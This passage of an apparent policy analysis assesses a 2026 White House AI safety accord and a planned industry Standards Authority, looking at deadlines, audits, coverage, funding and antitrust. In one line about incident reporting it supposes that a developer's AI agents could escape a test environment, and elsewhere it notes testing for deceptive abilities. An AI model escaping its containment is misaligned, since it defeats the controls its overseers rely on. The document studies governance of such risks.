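Dates make compliance with the accord much easier to check. The Seoul deadline seems to have prompted several companies to comply, but others missed it without consequences, so deadlines work best for companies that already intend to comply.

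The order of the deadlines is a little odd. Each company hires its auditor a month before it has to have minimum standards, so the auditor may at first have little to audit against. The board committee's meeting is due on the same day as those standards, so directors may review compliance with rules that are only days old. The board commitment is also weaker than the others. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim to have" the committee meet by then, so a company that holds no meeting could still say it had tried.

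The audits themselves have no deadline. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, receive its first report in 2028 and still have met every deadline. None of the six companies appears to have publicly named its auditor by early December, though they still had several weeks to do so.

### What is known about the Standards Authority

The idea for the Authority came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In July 2026 he proposed an American body, modeled on the brokers' self-regulator FINRA, that would test the most powerful AI systems before their public release. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, explains that companies would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Submission would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of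 releasing a model in the United States.

OpenAI publicly confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the planned standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Most of the other details come from unnamed sources. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on 24 September that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027.

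The companies originally wanted federal oversight, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). A Chinese summary of The Information's article, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), attributes the failure to public opposition from Zuckerberg and Huang. It adds that the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards within the industry before the government did anything more. If the unnamed sources are right, Zuckerberg and Huang helped stop a government-backed regulator and also shaped the voluntary accord that followed.

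The same summary lists four planned tasks:

- supporting outside tests of models before release
- setting rules for reporting safety and security incidents
- spelling out how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises
- certifying independent auditors

The working group had not decided whether the Authority should also test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but some of the group thought it lacked the resources to keep up. The people the group was considering for senior positions included Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser. It had not yet contacted all of them.

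If the Authority certified auditors, it would fill the largest gap in the accord, but probably too late for the first round. The six companies have to hire auditors by 31 December, which is about the earliest the Authority might open. This arrangement would also mean that three of the companies had set up the organisation that approves their own auditors.

Meta and many developers of open models would probably be outside the first round of assessments, although the Authority could add them later if their models became capable enough. In late September, the Authority had still not settled its membership rules or announced a chief executive. Its launch target runs into 2027, so in December it is best to treat the Authority as a plan and not give it credit for anything it might do.

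### Applying the five questions

Coverage depends on which developers we count and on whether Nvidia is one of them. Nvidia trains large models but mainly sells the chips that other developers use. This table uses the same list of companies as the earlier count for the Frontier Model Forum:

| Developers counted | Signed the accord | Planning the Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Eight American developers | 6 (75%) | 3 (38%) |
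| The same without Nvidia | 5 of 7 (71%) | 3 of 7 (43%) |
| Fourteen developers worldwide | 6 (43%) | 3 (21%) |
| The same without Nvidia | 5 of 13 (38%) | 3 of 13 (23%) |

Leaving out Nvidia changes little. The absent companies matter more, with Amazon and Microsoft missing from the American list and Alibaba, Cohere, DeepSeek, Mistral, Moonshot AI and Zhipu from the worldwide one. Still, the three companies behind the Authority make many of the most capable models, so the Authority could cover much of the immediate risk with few members.

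The next table gives a judgement on each question, followed by the evidence. An asterisk marks evidence from unnamed sources.

| Question | White House accord | Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Good in the United States, poor elsewhere. Six of eight American developers signed, but no Chinese or European ones. | Narrow. Three companies are planning it, and Meta and many open-model developers may be left out at first.* |
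| Authorisation | Strong for the signatories. A senior executive of each company signed, though Zuckerberg reportedly wrote the draft.* | Weak beyond the three companies. OpenAI has confirmed their work, but there are no settled membership rules.* |
| Match | Good on the four layers, poor on what else is needed. Amodei wanted limits on pace and Zuckerberg did not. | Good for the three companies, which all favour common standards. Poor for the industry, since Cohere's chief executive objects. |
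| Delivery | Too early to judge. Some practices already existed, and the first deadlines are on 31 December. | Nothing to judge yet. The companies hoped to launch by early 2027.* |
| Enforcement | Very weak. There is no penalty, and the companies choose their own auditors. | None yet. The plan follows FINRA's model, but without government oversight.* |

The accord is better authorised than a typical trade association's position, because no board spoke for companies that had never seen the text. But the fourth layer depends on the companies' boards of directors, who did not sign. That promise would be much more secure if each board passed a resolution creating the committee and giving it the power to hire and dismiss the auditor.

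On match, the signatories disagreed on the day they signed the accord about what it meant. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Huang told reporters developers were "moving together as one". Amodei said that the technology had "very real risks" and that how to address them was still under discussion. An official could accurately tell Congress that all six companies support outside audits, but not that all six think audits are enough.

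The judgement on enforcement could improve without any change to the accord. If a company wrote its audit promise into the safety framework that California law makes it follow, the state's attorney general could seek a penalty if the company broke that promise. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in carrying out the law will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. None of the six has to do this with its audit promise, so doing it would be good evidence that a company means to keep the promise.

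### Whether self-regulation delays the law or prepares it

Zuckerberg defended the accord to reporters as "a start" that the whole industry could accept. His defense has some merit, because several earlier voluntary promises later became law in California and the European Union. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, argues that the EU's AI Act largely copied the systems companies had already built. An audit that companies have tried for a year would also give legislators a better idea of what they can reasonably require.

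The political signs are less encouraging. Duball reports that Trump continues to oppose federal legislation. Speaker Johnson said that technological progress had made an earlier House task force's proposals obsolete and that agreement was "elusive". The president's adviser David Sacks treated the accord as an accomplishment in itself, saying that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. A voluntary programme can also reduce the pressure on regulators to act, as happened with coal ash and Responsible Care. If legislators cite the accord as a reason to wait, it will delay the law it was supposed to prepare for.

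Trump made a different argument. He praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and told reporters that it is very hard for an outsider to get into such complex models. The companies do have much of the expertise. That is a reason to borrow their staff, as the nuclear industry's inspectors do, but it doesn't show that each company should judge itself.

*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes two critics. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that it was wise to put so much faith in self-policing after the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal, who runs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, said that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race would reduce the risks, because the public bears the consequences of the companies'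 unsafe decisions.

Pascal's point about who bears the harm is the best argument against relying on the accord. A developer that rushes a model out gets all of the extra sales, while some of the harm falls on organisations like Hugging Face. An audit can show a company a risk but does not make it pay for the harm, as liability would. A court in San Francisco may soon consider how far that liability extends, because plaintiffs in a class action there accuse OpenAI of violating California's computer fraud law in the Hugging Face attack.

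Liability also has limits, because it usually applies only after the damage and a company cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth. It is also uncertain. Anthropic warned investors that it was unclear which laws might apply to harm caused by its systems. Audits and liability would work better together than either would alone. An auditor's report showing that a company knew about a flaw and ignored it would be strong evidence in court. Companies might then want their auditors to write less down, so a liability law would also need to require records.

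### Who should write the standards and pay for them

Gadinis wants standards and auditors independent of both the companies and the president. He argues that a Supreme Court decision in June 2026, Trump v. Slaughter, put every federal agency except the Federal Reserve under White House control. An AI regulator would therefore answer to a president who could fire its head at will. Trump has written that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

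His model is accounting. In 1973, accountants' organisations set up a committee in London to write international standards. It ran as a club for about 25 years, until the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) refused to recognise its standards unless it changed. From 2001, its board members worked full-time, gave up their ties to firms and received salaries from a foundation they did not control. In 2009, a group of regulators gained a veto over who could sit on the board, but no power over the standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use the standards.

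This history supports Gadinis's design but also shows how hard it would be to achieve without the government. The accountants reformed their standards body because they wanted the SEC to officially recognize their standards. Nobody has similar leverage over the three companies planning the Authority. A government could gain it by buying AI only from companies that meet independent standards. Gadinis is more convincing about how to limit the government's power over a standards body than about how to make one work without the government.

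The disagreement over funding also matters. Hassabis expects industry to provide most of the money because good testers and computing power are expensive. In their article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy reply that no AI company's money should influence the definition of "safe". They compare such funding to the way credit-rating agencies earned fees from the issuers whose securities they rated. They would let companies pay for shared testing equipment, but would keep the writing of standards separate and use only neutral money to fund that work.

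This is a sensible compromise. Companies would still pay for the most expensive part, but they couldn't threaten to cut off funding for the people who decide what counts as a pass. Neutral funding may be hard to find, though, especially while the administration opposes new regulation and philanthropists who care about AI safety have views of their own.

Nguyen and colleagues raise several problems that better funding would not solve. Companies now decide for each release whether to give testers access under confidentiality agreements, so an independent tester may see only what a company chooses to show. A body with early access to every leading model would be an obvious target for spies, and some of its findings might themselves be national security secrets. Allied governments may hesitate to accept standards from an American organisation that American companies fund.

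Measurement may be the hardest problem. A model can change after an auditor has tested it, and there is no settled science for assessing such systems. Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. An annual certificate, which might suit a factory, could be out of date within weeks. Testing after every major change would be better but would cost more.

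### The burden on smaller developers

An audit costs a small company a larger share of its revenue. If a thorough audit costs $5 million a year, that is 0.05 per cent of revenue for a developer with $10 billion and 10 per cent for one with $50 million, which could determine whether the smaller company trains its own models at all. Large developers could therefore gain from strict rules even if the rules were proposed sincerely. Aidan Gomez of Cohere made a similar complaint when he called the leading companies' plan a cartel, and some people in the industry fear that the Authority would make it harder for open-model developers to compete.

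The best reply is to make the requirements depend on what a model can do. A small company would need only a cheap initial test if its models cannot help with a serious cyberattack or a biological weapon, but should have to pay for thorough testing if they can, since the company's size doesn't make its models safer. Smaller developers could also pay lower fees for shared testing equipment. The Authority's fairness will depend heavily on who sets the threshold, and at present three companies would set it while their competitors would have to meet it.

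### The proposed antitrust exemption

Competitors that set standards together take a legal risk, especially if they exclude someone. The bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would reduce part of that risk by protecting developers that share information about certain threats, including loss of control. That protection would help the Authority most with incident reports. A developer could describe how its agents escaped from a test environment without worrying that a court would treat the exchange as collusion.

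The Authority's other tasks go beyond sharing information. Protection for information sharing would not clearly cover a refusal to certify a rival's auditor or a decision that a competitor's model had failed a test. Nor would it clearly cover a joint decision to delay training or release, which is the agreement with the greatest antitrust risk.

A narrow exemption is easier to defend, because companies could use a broad one to agree on launch dates or keep out a competitor in the name of safety. If Congress wants developers to be able to slow down together, it would be safer to have an agency approve and supervise each agreement, as the SEC once supervised brokers' fixed commissions.

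### What would change these judgements

The first useful evidence will come on 31 December, when the companies should have hired their auditors. The names alone will be informative. A firm with experience of testing frontier models, no other business with the company and permission to publish would be a good sign. A firm that also sold the company its safety controls would be a bad one. Over the following year, these events would justify changing the judgements:

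| Question | Would improve the judgement | Would worsen it |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Amazon, Microsoft or a foreign developer signs the accord, or Meta joins the Authority | A signatory withdraws, or the Authority opens with only its three founders |
| Authorisation | Boards formally adopt the accord, and the Authority gives smaller developers a vote | The three founders settle the Authority's rules before anyone else can join |
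| Match | Each signatory separately tells Congress that it supports making the four layers law | A signatory, or an association it funds, lobbies against such a law |
| Delivery | Companies publish the scope of their audits, the main findings and what they fixed | The deadlines pass without evidence, or a company leaves its riskiest models out of the audit |
| Enforcement | A law, an insurer or a government buyer makes independent audits compulsory | An auditor finds a serious failure, and the company releases the model anyway without consequences |
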